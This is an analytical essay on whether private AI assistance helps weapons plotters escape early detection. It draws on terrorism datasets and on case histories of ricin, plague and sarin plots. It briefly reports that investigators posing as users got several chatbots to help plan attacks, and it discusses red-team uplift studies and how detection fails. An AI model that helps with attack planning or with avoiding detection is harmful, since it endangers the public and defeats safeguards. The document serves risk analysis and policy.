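# Whether private AI help makes weapons plots harder to detect in their early stages

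## The argument that private AI help could hide a plot

People who set out to build a weapon usually lack some of the knowledge, materials, workspace or partners they need. To get these, they have had to deal with other people, some of whom have gone to the police. An AI system that answers questions in private could replace some of those contacts. Fewer people would then have a chance to notice the plot, and the risk of an attack might rise even if a patient expert could have taught the plotter the same things. The subject lies between terrorism studies and AI safety, where researchers have mostly asked whether AI makes plotters more skilled.

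The word "plot" here covers the whole effort from first research to attack, including efforts that never get that far. In *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), written for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova count at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 in which someone used generative AI. They open with a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI. Such a list includes only cases revealed by an arrest, an attack or some other disclosure, so it cannot show how many plotters used AI and went unnoticed, which is the number the argument depends on.

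### The stages of a plot

Most weapons plots go through roughly the same steps. In the early stages, the plotter reads about weapons and targets, chooses a weapon and makes a plan. The plotter then gets materials and equipment, produces the weapon, perhaps tests it, and attacks. Police trainers call this kind of sequence the "terrorist attack cycle", and *Using Artificial Intelligence to Disrupt Terrorist Operations* cites a police officer's guide to it. Real plots are less orderly. Someone who fails at production goes back to research, often with a much more specific question than before.

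Many weapons have a technical bottleneck, one production step at which most attempts fail. Its severity varies enormously. An attack with a car hardly has one, while a biological weapon demands laboratory skill that people mostly acquire by practice. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) names technical incompetence and poor logistics as major causes of failed terrorist attacks. Many groups never attempt a weapon with a hard bottleneck, partly because, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, vehicles, guns and conventional bombs already serve their aims with relatively little technical sophistication.

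An invented plotter, Tobias, works alone and wants to build a weapon he has only read about. When he gets stuck, he writes to a university lecturer with a question that is odd coming from a layman. He also joins an online group of people who share his grievance and asks there, and one of the members is an informant. He places an order, and the supplier wonders why a private customer wants the product. He tells his brother that people will soon be sorry. Later he rents a workshop, and the owner starts to wonder about his hours.

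The lecturer, the informant, the supplier, the brother and the workshop owner are all observers because each could notice part of what Tobias is doing and report it. An organisation can also be an observer, and an AI company may be one. Tobias's detectable footprint is everything through which outsiders could notice him (contacts, purchases, messages, records). Interdiction happens when an observer calls the police and they stop him before the attack, usually by arresting him.

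If Tobias has a chatbot that will help him, he can ask it what he would have asked the lecturer, and when an answer does not work, he can describe the problem and ask again. The lecturer never gets the letter and the informant never meets him. But the supplier still gets the order, and the workshop owner still sees the lights on at night. His brother still hears the threat, because Tobias was not looking for technical help when he made it. A disclosure of intent that serves no technical purpose is called leakage, and it is not obvious that a better source of technical answers would reduce it.

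### Four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Police catch some plots because of contacts that the plotters make in the early stages.
2. An AI system can replace at least some of those contacts.
3. Observers are less likely to notice and report the AI use than the contacts it replaces.
4. Some of the plotters who escape notice in this way could complete the weapon.

Therefore, other things being equal, private AI help raises the expected number of attacks even if it does not change any plotter's technical ability.

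Assessing the first premise requires case histories that record what first brought each plot to police attention, and at what stage. There is good reason to think that human sources and ordinary police work matter a great deal. In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) studied 176 thwarted or failed plots against American targets and credited most of the successes to conventional law enforcement and domestic intelligence collection. That finding does not distinguish between tips from people like the lecturer and tips from people like the brother. The argument requires both premises to hold for the same contacts. If most tips come from people like the brother, the first premise is true only of contacts to which the second does not apply, and the argument fails.

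The second premise needs evidence about why plotters approached other people. A chatbot may satisfy someone who wanted an explanation, but it will not satisfy someone who wanted materials, money or a comrade. AI must also be compared with what plotters would otherwise have done. Many would have used a search engine, which involves no lecturer either, so for them switching to AI removes no observer. The model must also provide the help, and companies train their models to refuse such requests. These refusals are unreliable. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help with attack planning from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

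The third premise compares two chances of getting caught, and the chance on the AI side depends heavily on where the model runs. A company that runs a hosted model on its own servers can log and review conversations, and may report a user to the police. An open-weight model runs on the user's own machine, where no company sees the conversations. The premise is therefore much easier to defend for open-weight models. For hosted models, it depends on what companies look for and what they do when they find it. A writer for GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, similarly argues that radicalisation was at least partly observable in every case that someone disrupted, whereas counterterrorism officials cannot see conversations with an AI system. The claim about disrupted cases is close to a truism, since nobody can disrupt what nobody has noticed. The claim about AI conversations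 is about current arrangements between companies and the authorities, which can change.

Even if all four premises hold, AI help could make plots easier to detect overall, because some plotters would otherwise have read books and kept quiet, without writing to a lecturer or joining a group. If they now put their questions to a hosted model, they create a record where there was none and expose themselves to an observer they would otherwise have avoided. The premises don't cover these people. The net effect is the number of plotters whom AI hides minus the number whom it exposes, which is why the conclusion includes the qualifier "other things being equal".

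The fourth premise is about who the newly hidden plotters are. A man who alarms a lecturer with his first letter may be clumsy in other ways, and clumsy plotters tend to fail at the bottleneck or get caught a little later. The paper *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026) gives a related reason for caution, which is that a plotter who has help with planning must still acquire materials, build the weapon and deploy it without being detected. Evidence for the fourth premise therefore has to show how often plotters fail in these later stages and how often someone notices them.

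A weapon that fits one premise also tends to fit another poorly. Nearly anyone who escapes notice can carry out an attack with a car, which supports the fourth premise, but such an attacker has little reason to consult an expert. Someone plotting to use a biological weapon has many reasons to seek expert help, but a poor chance of succeeding even after asking for it. The argument is strongest for weapons between these extremes, which are hard enough that people look for help but easy enough that some of those who get it could succeed.

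### Why risk can rise when skill does not

Suppose that a hundred people start plots. Police stop sixty of them in the early stages. The other forty go on to production, where one in ten gets past the bottleneck, so there are four attacks. Now suppose that twenty of the sixty use AI instead of the contacts that would have given them away. Sixty people then reach production instead of forty. The bottleneck still stops nine in ten, but there are six attacks instead of four.

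These figures are invented, and changing them shows where the result is fragile. If the twenty newcomers are only half as competent as the rest, they add one attack instead of two. If suppliers report all twenty at the next stage, they add none. (The general rule is that the chances at each stage multiply.)

A plotter whom nobody interrupts also has time to fail and try again. If each attempt has an independent one in ten chance of success, three attempts give about a 27 percent chance of at least one success, even if the plotter's skill does not improve. But each attempt uses up materials, and buying more leaves more evidence of the plot.

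The common reassurance that the AI told the plotter nothing new therefore does not settle whether it made the plot harder to detect. Suppose the chatbot gives Tobias the same answer the lecturer would have given. He would learn the same thing either way, but if he wrote to the lecturer, someone outside the plot would have a strange letter in her inbox.

### The usual focus on technical help

Most research and most company policy deals with the other route to an attack, in which AI makes the plotter more capable. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a good guide to this route because it draws on over 100 experts and on nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its chapter on biological and chemical risks covers what models know and how much that knowledge helps. In one study it cites, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94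 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols.

Developers set their safety thresholds in the same terms. OpenAI, as Bengio and colleagues describe its policy, rates a model "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Anthropic ties its safety levels partly to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge and abilities, and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels". In 2025 all three released models with extra safeguards against weapons-related requests. OpenAI and Anthropic did so because they could not rule out that a model had reached its threshold.

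The standard experiment is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Since law and treaties restrict work on actual weapons, researchers often substitute a harmless task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier uplift studies found small effects or none, while a more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. An early example of the general approach is a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the attackers, run by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024). Teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone, to test whether the model helped close a gap in knowledge.

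A study that compares a team using the internet with a team using the internet and a chatbot can serve its purpose well and still miss the effect on detection, because neither team has to write to a lecturer who might become alarmed. Bengio and colleagues' list of gaps in the evidence on biological and chemical risk includes the rarity of realistic studies, the neglect of chemical weapons and the dispute over whether AI helps novices or experts more, but not whether AI makes a plotter harder to catch.

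Sceptics also tend to focus on what AI newly makes possible. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* judges the threat by what terrorists can do with generative AI that they could not do before. Tobias could already get his answer without AI, but with private AI help, fewer people may know that he asked.

### GovAI's report on bomb plots

*AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes two ways future AI systems could increase the risk from conventional bombs. They could raise plotters' technical skill by giving better help than the plotters could otherwise get, or they could make plotters harder to detect. GovAI lists the report among the publications of Luca Righetti, a senior research fellow who leads a team on national security risks from advanced AI.

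A future system might make a plot harder to detect by giving better advice on how to avoid getting caught, or by reducing the need to contact other people for support. The difference matters for safeguards because a request for advice on avoiding the police reveals something about the person making it, and a developer can train a model to refuse it. A person can stop relying on contacts without making any such request. Tobias could ask only technical questions, get answers, and never write to the lecturer, all without thinking about the police.

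But if the AI refuses to answer the technical questions, he may go back to the lecturer. A refusal may therefore help even when the information is available elsewhere, as long as he has to get it from a person who might report him. If he can find it with a search engine, the refusal doesn't have this benefit.

GovAI's evidence comes from a preliminary review of past terrorism cases, which found precedents for both channels. The closest parallel is with mentors, since some plotters already receive guidance over the internet from other terrorists. GovAI compares this with AI systems' emerging abilities to work with images and sound as well as text, troubleshoot, and tailor guidance to the person asking. Such a mentor is unlikely to report his pupil, but he may be under surveillance or be an informant, so replacing him with AI could still deprive the authorities of a lead.

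GovAI also shows that law enforcement foils a large fraction of bomb plots, and argues from this that the detection channel is important and that current safety evaluations may be neglecting it. The fraction matters because the same drop in detection causes a larger proportional increase in undetected plots when police now stop most of them. If police stop ninety plots in a hundred and AI reduces that to eighty, the number that get through doubles, from ten to twenty. If police stop only ten in a hundred and AI reduces that to zero, the number that get through rises from ninety to a hundred, or about 11 percent.

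However, the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots* recommends strong scepticism towards counts of foiled plots, since terrorism is a secret activity and the information is often scarce or dubious. The same researcher's chronology of jihadism in Europe includes a foiled plot only if there is sound evidence of intent, a specified target or an official statement that an attack was in the making, and material steps towards carrying it out. This sensible rule leaves out plots that police ended while they were still only talk and reading, which are the plots in which early contacts mattered most. A high share of foiled plots supports GovAI's claim that detection matters in general, but it shows little about how police learned of each plot or how much detection depends on contacts that AI could replace.

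GovAI concludes that assessments of AI risk should consider how AI affects plotters' ability to evade the detection strategies police now use, as well as the technical knowledge it provides that has both peaceful and violent uses. Developers would then need to ask whom the user would otherwise have had to ask, in addition to the usual question of whether a model's answer is dangerous.

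## Which clues have exposed past plots

GovAI's argument depends on how often police stop plots and how they learn of them. Several groups of researchers have compiled lists of terrorist plots from news reports, court papers and government statements, and recorded where they could whether each plot was stopped and how police learned of it. The main lists cover plots against American targets, most of which involved guns or bombs.

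### The share of plots that police foil

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 plots from 1999 to 2009 in which the plotters meant to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. The authorities foiled 68 of the plots, or 79 percent, and the other 18 went ahead, counting attacks that misfired. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, found a similar share for jihadist plots alone. Its *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. The authorities or members of the public foiled 82 percent of them completely or in part.

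Jensen, Doody and colleagues (2023) found a much lower figure in *The Mobilization Puzzle*. Their dataset, PIRUS-Plots, is broader and covers 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes, planned or committed, from 1990 to 2021. Of the crimes that weren't financial (all but 232), police foiled about half before the plotter could use a weapon. The share was 64 percent for plots meant to kill or injure at least four people, 41 percent for smaller attacks on people, and 14 percent for attacks on property.

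Much of the gap between the datasets comes from the kinds of plot they include. Strom and colleagues left out more than 135 small attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, none of which was foiled. Including them would have lowered the share of foiled plots in their dataset from 79 percent to about 31 percent.

Complicated plots fail especially often. Holding other factors constant, Jensen and colleagues found that the odds of success were 82 percent lower for bombings and assassinations than for simpler attacks. START also found more bombings among the foiled plots and more armed assaults among the successful ones. This fits GovAI's emphasis on detection in bomb plots, although some bombers fail because the bomb doesn't work.

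### What first raised the alarm

Strom and colleagues looked for the "initial clue" to each of their 68 foiled plots, meaning the report that first gave the authorities reasonable suspicion. More than 80 percent of these clues came from the police or the public. That figure combines very different sources, however. Federal agents supplied 20 of the clues, state and local police 15, and members of the public 20, while intelligence agencies supplied the remaining 13. Sorting the same clues by type is more informative:

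| First clue | Foiled plots |
|---|---|
| Link to known terrorism suspects or to earlier terrorist activity | 17 |
| Tip from the public about a specific plot | 12 |
| Plotter's approach to an undercover agent or informant | 12 |
| Investigation of another crime | 12 |
| Report of suspicious activity | 10 |
| Attempt to find partners or join a plot online | 3 |
| Threat made directly to the target | 2 |

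Very few of these clues resemble Tobias's letter to the lecturer. The ten reports of suspicious activity were about things like paramilitary training, violent rants and incriminating documents, and none was about a strange technical question. One of the twelve public tips could have come from a worried specialist, but Strom and colleagues put such tips in the same category as those from a plotter's brother.

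The closest match is the plotter who approached an undercover agent or informant. Together with the online attempts, these approaches account for 15 of the 68 first clues, or 22 percent. But in the example Strom and colleagues give, an extremist asks a supposed comrade for help getting explosives, which a chatbot cannot supply. Their sample may also understate the role of specialists, since only seven of the 86 plots involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and plotters have more reason to consult a specialist about those.

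In PIRUS-Plots, people who were not close to the plotter exposed more plots than relatives or friends did. Police first learned of 33 percent of foiled mass-casualty plots from members of the community and about 10 percent from relatives or friends. Informants and undercover agents accounted for 25 percent, separate criminal investigations for 14 percent, social media for about 10 percent and police surveillance for 2 percent.

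START's figures for jihadist plots look almost like the reverse. Surveillance was the main reason 36 percent of the foiled plots were stopped, informants 29 percent, community tips 14 percent and family tips 3 percent. One reason for the difference may be that police watched jihadists more closely. Jensen and colleagues found that jihadists were behind 42 percent of the plots that police foiled using informants or undercover agents. Another reason is probably the coding, because police often stop a plot by a different means from the one that first alerted them to it.

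Dahl describes in detail a plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey. In January 2006, some of the plotters took a video of their weapons training to an electronics shop to get it copied. An employee watched it and called the police the next day. The FBI then placed two informants in the group and waited until May 2007, when two of the men tried to buy machine guns from one of the informants. A researcher could reasonably credit this case to a tip or to an informant, but either way, a routine errand exposed the plotters after they had begun training with weapons.

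Dahl counts every source that contributed instead of choosing one. Of the 89 domestic plots that outsiders thwarted, 66 involved an informant, an undercover agent or a tip from the public. Intercepted communications contributed in 11 cases, and chance encounters with the police in 8. These counts don't show which source came first.

Another difficulty is that the public record often doesn't show what started an investigation. In *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014) tested official claims about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) by examining what had led to the investigations of 225 people. All had links to al-Qaeda or its ideology and, since the September 2001 attacks, had been indicted or convicted by the United States or had died before an indictment. Tips from relatives or the local community started the investigations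 of 40 people, informants 36, reports of suspicious activity from others 19, and NSA surveillance of any kind 17. For 62 people, or 28 percent, the public record did not show how the investigation began.

Because of those 62 cases, the share of all cases that began with a family or community tip could be anywhere from 18 percent, if none of the 62 did, to 45 percent, if all of them did. The figures also count people instead of plots, and some of those people had no plan to attack anyone, including four who were involved in sending about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab.

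### How far the plotters had got

START sorted 114 of its 121 plots by the stage at which someone discovered them and the stage they had reached when they ended.

| Stage | Plots discovered at this stage | Plots that ended at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Communication of intent | 61 | 14 |
| Acquiring capability | 13 | 30 |
| Practice and training | 1 | 2 |
| Plan laid out | 6 | 26 |
| Implementation | 30 | 42 |
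| After the fact | 3 | n/a |

START's first stage, which begins when a plotter communicates an intention to attack, roughly matches the early stages of a plot as defined here. By that measure, the authorities or other outsiders discovered 54 percent of the plots early. Some plotters choose a target and a method before they look for weapons, so a few of the six plots discovered after the plotters had laid out a plan may also count as early.

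Plots seldom ended as soon as they were discovered. Of the 61 plots discovered at the first stage, 13 ended there and 21 ended while the plotter was trying to acquire weapons or other capabilities. Another 14 continued until the plotter had a full plan, probably so that investigators could gather enough evidence for a trial, and 12 continued to the attempted attack. For the argument about AI, when a plot is discovered matters more than when arrests are made, because police who are watching a plot can usually choose when to end it.

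As its name implies, START's first stage covers plots discovered after the plotter told someone about the intended attack or let it slip. Asking a technical question under an innocent pretext doesn't reveal that intent. Many of the 61 plots would therefore have been no harder to detect if the plotters had had a better source of technical answers.

The other datasets are harder to divide by stage. A relative's call to the police counts as a tip whether it follows a first angry remark or the discovery of a weapon. Jensen and colleagues did code the stage at which police became aware of each plot, so PIRUS-Plots could be used to compare plots across ideologies. Strom and colleagues' categories allow only a partial division. In their data, a stockpile of weapons or materials was never the first clue to a plot, although stockpiles were among the most common discoveries once police were investigating.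 Strom and colleagues could not explain why.

This result suggests that purchases of materials may not expose plotters whose use of AI kept them hidden earlier. In these cases, police found the materials because another clue had led them to look. But the result may not apply to weapons that require unusual ingredients. Many of the plotters in these datasets wanted guns, and as Jensen and colleagues point out, buying a gun legally in the United States rarely raises suspicion.

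Early planning also produces fewer acts that an observer would think worth reporting. START's *Validation of the Nationwide Suspicious Activity Reporting (SAR) Initiative* (2014) compared past terrorism cases with the 16 types of warning behaviour that American police are trained to recognise. The researchers found 255 such behaviours in one set of 48 cases and judged that outsiders could have observed 121 of them. Someone observed or reported 72, or 28 percent of the 255. Among the observable behaviours, the rate was almost 90 percent for those that were openly criminal and 45 percent for those that were not in themselves criminal.

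The same study covered another 303 cases, with 2,541 acts of preparation, a fifth of which fell outside the 16 official types. Most of that fifth were meetings, phone calls, emails and journeys, which tend to be legal and to happen early in the planning. A letter to a lecturer is a similar act. So the early contacts that AI replaces are often ones that nobody would have reported.

### Which behaviour goes with getting caught

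Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2019) examined American cases from 1972 to 2013 in *Suspicious preoperational activities and law enforcement interdiction of terrorist plots*. Police were more likely to stop plots in which the plotters made threats, recruited or raised money, or watched a target. The use of false documents was more common in plots that succeeded. The effect of each behaviour also depended on what else the plotters did.

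Threats and recruitment involve other people, but neither is a way of getting technical knowledge. The 2014 START study is more relevant. It found that plotters who tried to acquire expertise were significantly less likely to complete their attacks. But the category, as defined, covers only attempts that would make a reasonable person suspicious, and Jensen and colleagues' examples include military-style training in public. A quiet question to a specialist might never have been recorded. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a long investigation gives police and prosecutors time to discover and document behaviour that would otherwise have left no record.

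Jensen and colleagues' comparison of successful and unsuccessful plots has a related problem. They estimated that an informant's presence reduced the odds of success by 93 percent and a bystander's tip by 92 percent. But police often send an informant into a plot they already know about, so part of the informant's estimated effect must come from the plotters having already lost their main advantage, secrecy.

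Not every clue leads to an arrest. Strom and colleagues found that in four of the 18 plots that went ahead, the authorities had received a clue and apparently failed to pursue it fully. In three others, the attacker was already under investigation or court supervision, or had aroused suspicion at an airport the day before. In half of the foiled plots, the police needed further evidence before they opened a full investigation. Losing a first clue because a plotter used private AI would therefore increase the chance of an attack by less than a count of first clues suggests.

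### People who plot alone

If contacts expose plots, people who work alone should get further, and in the simplest comparisons they do. Nearly 30 percent of the lone plotters in Strom and colleagues' sample carried out their attacks, compared with 16 percent of groups. Among the groups, small ones succeeded less often than large ones (11 percent compared with 20 percent).

The gap is wider in START's data on jihadist plots. About 63 percent of the definite and possible "lone wolves" had at least some success, compared with about a fifth of all the plots. START defines a true lone wolf as someone who had no direct outside guidance and never met fellow conspirators or people he took to be like-minded. Two thirds of the plots involved a single perpetrator, but only 14 percent involved a true lone wolf.

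Part of that gap comes from START's definition of a lone wolf, which excludes a man who plots alone but confides in an undercover officer he takes for a fellow jihadist. Many of the loners whom police caught through a contact are therefore not counted as lone wolves. Still, the figures suggest that about half of all the plots had a single perpetrator who dealt with others. A private source of help could make the most difference to these people, if technical help was what they wanted from the contact.

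PIRUS-Plots offers some support for the idea that contacts expose plotters. Lone plotters tried to recruit others in 16 percent of plots, compared with 64 percent for those with co-conspirators, and they less often showed the other warning behaviours that Jensen and colleagues recorded. Once the statistical model accounted for recruitment, threats, informants and tips, working alone no longer had a clear effect on success. Lone plotters' estimated odds of success were still about double, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

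Contacts also help plotters. In the same model, each additional link in a plotter's extremist network was associated with 26 percent higher odds of success. If a plotter replaces a useful accomplice with a less useful chatbot, the plot may become harder to detect but also less likely to work.

Lone plotting became more common before the public had capable chatbots. It accounted for 38 percent of the crimes in PIRUS-Plots in the 1990s and 71 percent from 2011 to 2021. A future rise in lone attacks would therefore be weak evidence that AI had an effect.

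### Missing plots and stings

All these counts leave out plots that nobody discovered. A completed attack usually reveals the plot behind it, so the missing plots are mostly those that ended without an attack, because the plotter lost interest, failed to build the weapon or never got beyond talking. Dahl found only nine abandoned plots among 176 unsuccessful ones and calls such cases rare, or at least rarely known, but the true number may be far higher.

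Counting the missing plots would lower the share that police foil. It would also suggest that many of the foiled plots would have collapsed without police intervention.

Inclusion rules exclude other early cases, as in the University of Oslo's chronology. For PIRUS-Plots, Jensen and colleagues required at least one concrete step towards the crime, such as surveilling a target or trying to get a weapon. Gruenewald, Parkin and colleagues (2015), in the full report on the 2014 START study, acknowledge that databases of extremist crimes and indictments cannot be used to tell whether a warning behaviour predicts terrorism, because they leave out harmless people who behaved the same way. Dahl's list has a similar limitation, since it contains only unsuccessful plots and informants may have been just as common in successful ones. *American jihadi terrorism* (2016) found few earlier quantitative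 studies that directly compared successful and unsuccessful jihadist plots against the United States.

Stings push the figures in the other direction. In a sting, undercover officers or informants pose as accomplices or suppliers and let a suspect proceed under their control. Most of the 12 plots in START's data that were discovered early and went on to an attempted attack were stings in which officers provided weapons that could not work. Each counts as a foiled plot, although some of the suspects might never have found a real accomplice or weapon. Critics describe some stings as entrapment. Stings have probably affected recent figures more than older ones, because informants were present in nearly 40 percent of PIRUS-Plots cases from 2011 to 2021, up from 23 percent in the decade before.

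### A range for early discovery

START's table allows a rough correction for stings. In the table, 61 of 114 plots were discovered early, or 54 percent. Police allowed 26 of those 61 to continue to a full plan or an attempted attack. If none of the 26 would have existed without undercover officers, removing them leaves 35 of 88, or 40 percent. A stricter correction would also remove the 21 plots that ended while the plotter was seeking weapons or other capabilities, on the assumption that the supplier was always an informant. That leaves 14 of 67, or 21 percent, but almost certainly removes some genuine plots.

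A defensible range for known jihadist plots in the United States is therefore about 20 to 55 percent. Counting undiscovered plots would lower the share by an unknown amount. There is no defensible range for terrorist plots in general. Even the American figure includes every kind of early discovery, from a threat that a neighbour overheard to a request for help that reached an informant.

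## What gave away chemical, biological and radiological plots

An expert's suspicions should matter most for weapons that few people know how to make. Strom and colleagues' sample contains very few plots of this kind, so individual case histories are better evidence. In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) examined more than 270 alleged cases from the twentieth century involving germs or natural poisons such as ricin. He could substantiate 27 of the 54 that allegedly involved terrorists. He sorts the cases by whether the culprit used, threatened to use or only possessed an agent, so readers have to work out for themselves how the authorities discovered each one.

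Six fairly well-documented cases are enough to test the argument, but too few to calculate a rate. None involved radioactive material. Carus mentions press reports that members of the Aryan Republican Army, an American white supremacist group, said they could get radioactive isotopes, but police found none on the members they arrested.

All six plots predate capable chatbots, so judging whether AI would have removed a clue takes some guesswork. One test that favours the argument is to assume the plotter had a private AI system that answered every technical question correctly, then ask whether the contact that exposed the plot would still have happened.

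### Suppliers and carriers

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who inspected wells and tanks for an Ohio food-testing laboratory, ordered plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to researchers. He falsely claimed to own a laboratory, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*, and the collection sent him the vials. A few days after ordering, he phoned to ask about the order. HeraldNet reports that the employee who took the call became suspicious and notified the authorities, and that federal agents went to Harris's home the day after the bacteria arrived. They found three vials in his car's glove compartment.

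Harris made an odd telephone call that worried a stranger. Of the six cases, his is the most like that of Tobias, who wrote to the lecturer. But Harris was calling about a parcel and would have had the same reason to call however much he knew about plague, so private AI help would not have removed this clue. Advice on avoiding suspicion might have kept him from being noticed, but he would have had to ask for it.

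Other people had known for some time that Harris held extreme views. A spokesman for his employer told The Spokesman-Review that Harris had told colleagues he was a white supremacist and was "very open about it." Nothing suggests that any of them called the police before his arrest. The telephone operator knew much less about him but did report him, presumably because the operator could connect something odd to a dangerous product.

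It is not clear that Harris was plotting anything. Officers found grenade triggers and homemade explosive devices in his house, but he said that he wanted the bacteria for research on a book about defence against germ warfare. The judge in the case, Kinneary (1997), in *U.S. v. Harris*, describes an indictment for wire fraud and mail fraud. Harris pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and got 18 months' probation, as The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reports. His case therefore shows that a supplier can notice a worrying customer, but not that the supplier prevented an attack. (Congress passed a law the next year that began to control transfers of the most dangerous agents, as a later hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives recalled.)

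Harris was also the subject of a false alarm. In February 1998 the FBI received information that he and another man were testing "military-grade anthrax" near Las Vegas, and arrested them both. The substance turned out to be a vaccine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Case Accusations Against 2 Men Dropped*, and the Justice Department (1998) moved within days to dismiss the charges. Human observers make mistakes, so some of the reports that AI might prevent would have been wrong.

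Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old Saudi student in Texas, wanted to build a bomb, not a chemical weapon. His case is relevant because he needed chemicals and because American prosecutors charged him with attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, a category that includes bombs. In early 2011 the freight company handling one of his orders sent it back and called the police, according to an affidavit that the Justice Department summarised that February. The supplier reported the same order to the FBI, and prosecutors later presented that report as evidence, according to a 2012 Justice Department statement.

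The freight company told the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking that the shipment matched the suspicious-shipment profiles in its security rules and did not seem to fit any known commercial use. CBS News' *Texas bomb plot* calls the two companies' reports of the same purchase the break in the case. The reports also led the FBI quickly to Aldawsari, because he had ordered under his own name.

Aldawsari apparently went unnoticed while he did his reading, chose a weapon and collected some of the materials, before any company raised the alarm. The FBI said that he had researched several targets, and agents who searched his flat found other chemicals, wiring and a journal about his wish to commit jihad. AI could have changed how he did his research, but the research had not exposed him, and he would still have had to order the chemical.

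### Relatives and acquaintances

Some members of the Minnesota Patriots Council, a tax-protest group, obtained ricin in the early 1990s. Carus describes two reports to the authorities. In May 1991 Scott Loverink told a sheriff's office that members were talking about bombing a federal building and using ricin to murder a sheriff's deputy. A year later the wife of one member, Douglas Baker, told another sheriff's office that he had a substance that could kill on contact and that he had threatened her with a shotgun. She later brought in a can from home, and the FBI found ricin inside.

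The plotters got technical help from a man in Oregon, who sold them written directions together with the raw material. AI can partly replace this sort of contact, since a chatbot could have supplied the directions. But the seller was a tax protester himself and wrote books for people with similar views. He had little reason to go to the police, and Carus gives no sign that he did. Replacing him would not have made this plot harder to detect, unless the authorities had been watching him.

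Loverink reported what the members said they would do, and Baker's wife reported a threat and a substance in her home. Private AI help would probably not have affected either report. Both came after the members bought the material in April 1991, so neither falls within the early stages as defined here, although Loverink's came only about a month after the purchase.

The case of Thomas Leahy, a Wisconsin man whom Carus classes among those who made threats, supports the argument a little more. In January 1997 his wife told the police that he had many books about poisons, that he was growing something in dishes, and that he had boasted it could kill people without a trace. A search turned up ricin. His books were part of what alarmed her, and if he had learned from a chatbot instead, she would have seen fewer of them. But she had also seen the dishes and heard the boast, and she was already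 afraid of him.

Both wives had the evidence in their homes, and both had their own reasons to want police protection. A plotter who lives alone has nobody at home to notice such evidence, whether or not they use AI.

### Purchases noticed from abroad

In June 2018 German police arrested a Tunisian man in Cologne, whom officials named only as Sief Allah H., and found ricin and bomb components in his flat. The authorities had two leads. The Jamestown Foundation's *Foiled Ricin Plot Raises Specter of More Sophisticated IS-Inspired Attacks* reports that in May an American intelligence service had told Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, about suspicious purchases he had made online. Other accounts say the warning was British. A member of the public had also reported him as a likely radical. KSL's *Tip from public helped Germany foil ricin attack plot* reports that, according to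 the head of the BfV, this tip helped confirm the agency's suspicions.

Prosecutors alleged that he had made the ricin from instructions that Islamic State had posted online. If so, he got technical help without asking a lecturer. If he had used AI instead of a web page, the purchases and the signs of radicalisation would still have been there.

That conclusion depends on how the foreign service noticed the purchases, which intelligence agencies seldom explain. If it started with the purchases, AI would have made no difference. If it was watching visitors to Islamic State's channels and saw Sief Allah H. looking for instructions there, the investigation could have lost its first step had he asked a private AI system instead. The question matters beyond this case. Germany later stopped another ricin plot, in Castrop-Rauxel, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Ricin's Round Two* describes a renewed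 debate about how much German police rely on American warnings.

A court sentenced Sief Allah H. to ten years in prison in 2020 and his wife, an accomplice, to eight years in 2021. As her case shows, people who live with a plotter don't always report the plot.

### Warnings that did not stop Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing twelve people by the count at the time. The cult's size and reach made it conspicuous. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) lists about 50,000 members (most of them in Russia), more than $1 billion in assets, and offices in Bonn, New York, Moscow and Sri Lanka.

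People outside the cult noticed and told the police. Hirata (2001), a lawyer in a group opposing Aum, writes that in April 1994 lawyers reported its leader's sermons and statements about sarin to police in Kanagawa, but the police did not start watching the cult. Aum released sarin in Matsumoto that June, and the lawyers reported the cult again in September. As an opponent of Aum, Hirata had an interest in showing that the police ignored good advice, but evidence from the police also supports this account.

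On 16 November 1994 a police laboratory reported finding a substance left behind by sarin in soil near one of the Aum cult's sites. Nine days later, according to *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'*, a news report about the National Police Agency, officials drew up a plan to search Aum's premises within two to three months. They intended to use the cult's confinement of a former nurse as the legal ground. The subway attack came almost four months later. More than 2,500 officers began the searches only on 22 March, and even then the immediate legal ground was an abduction (Religion in Modern Asia Newsletter, 1995).

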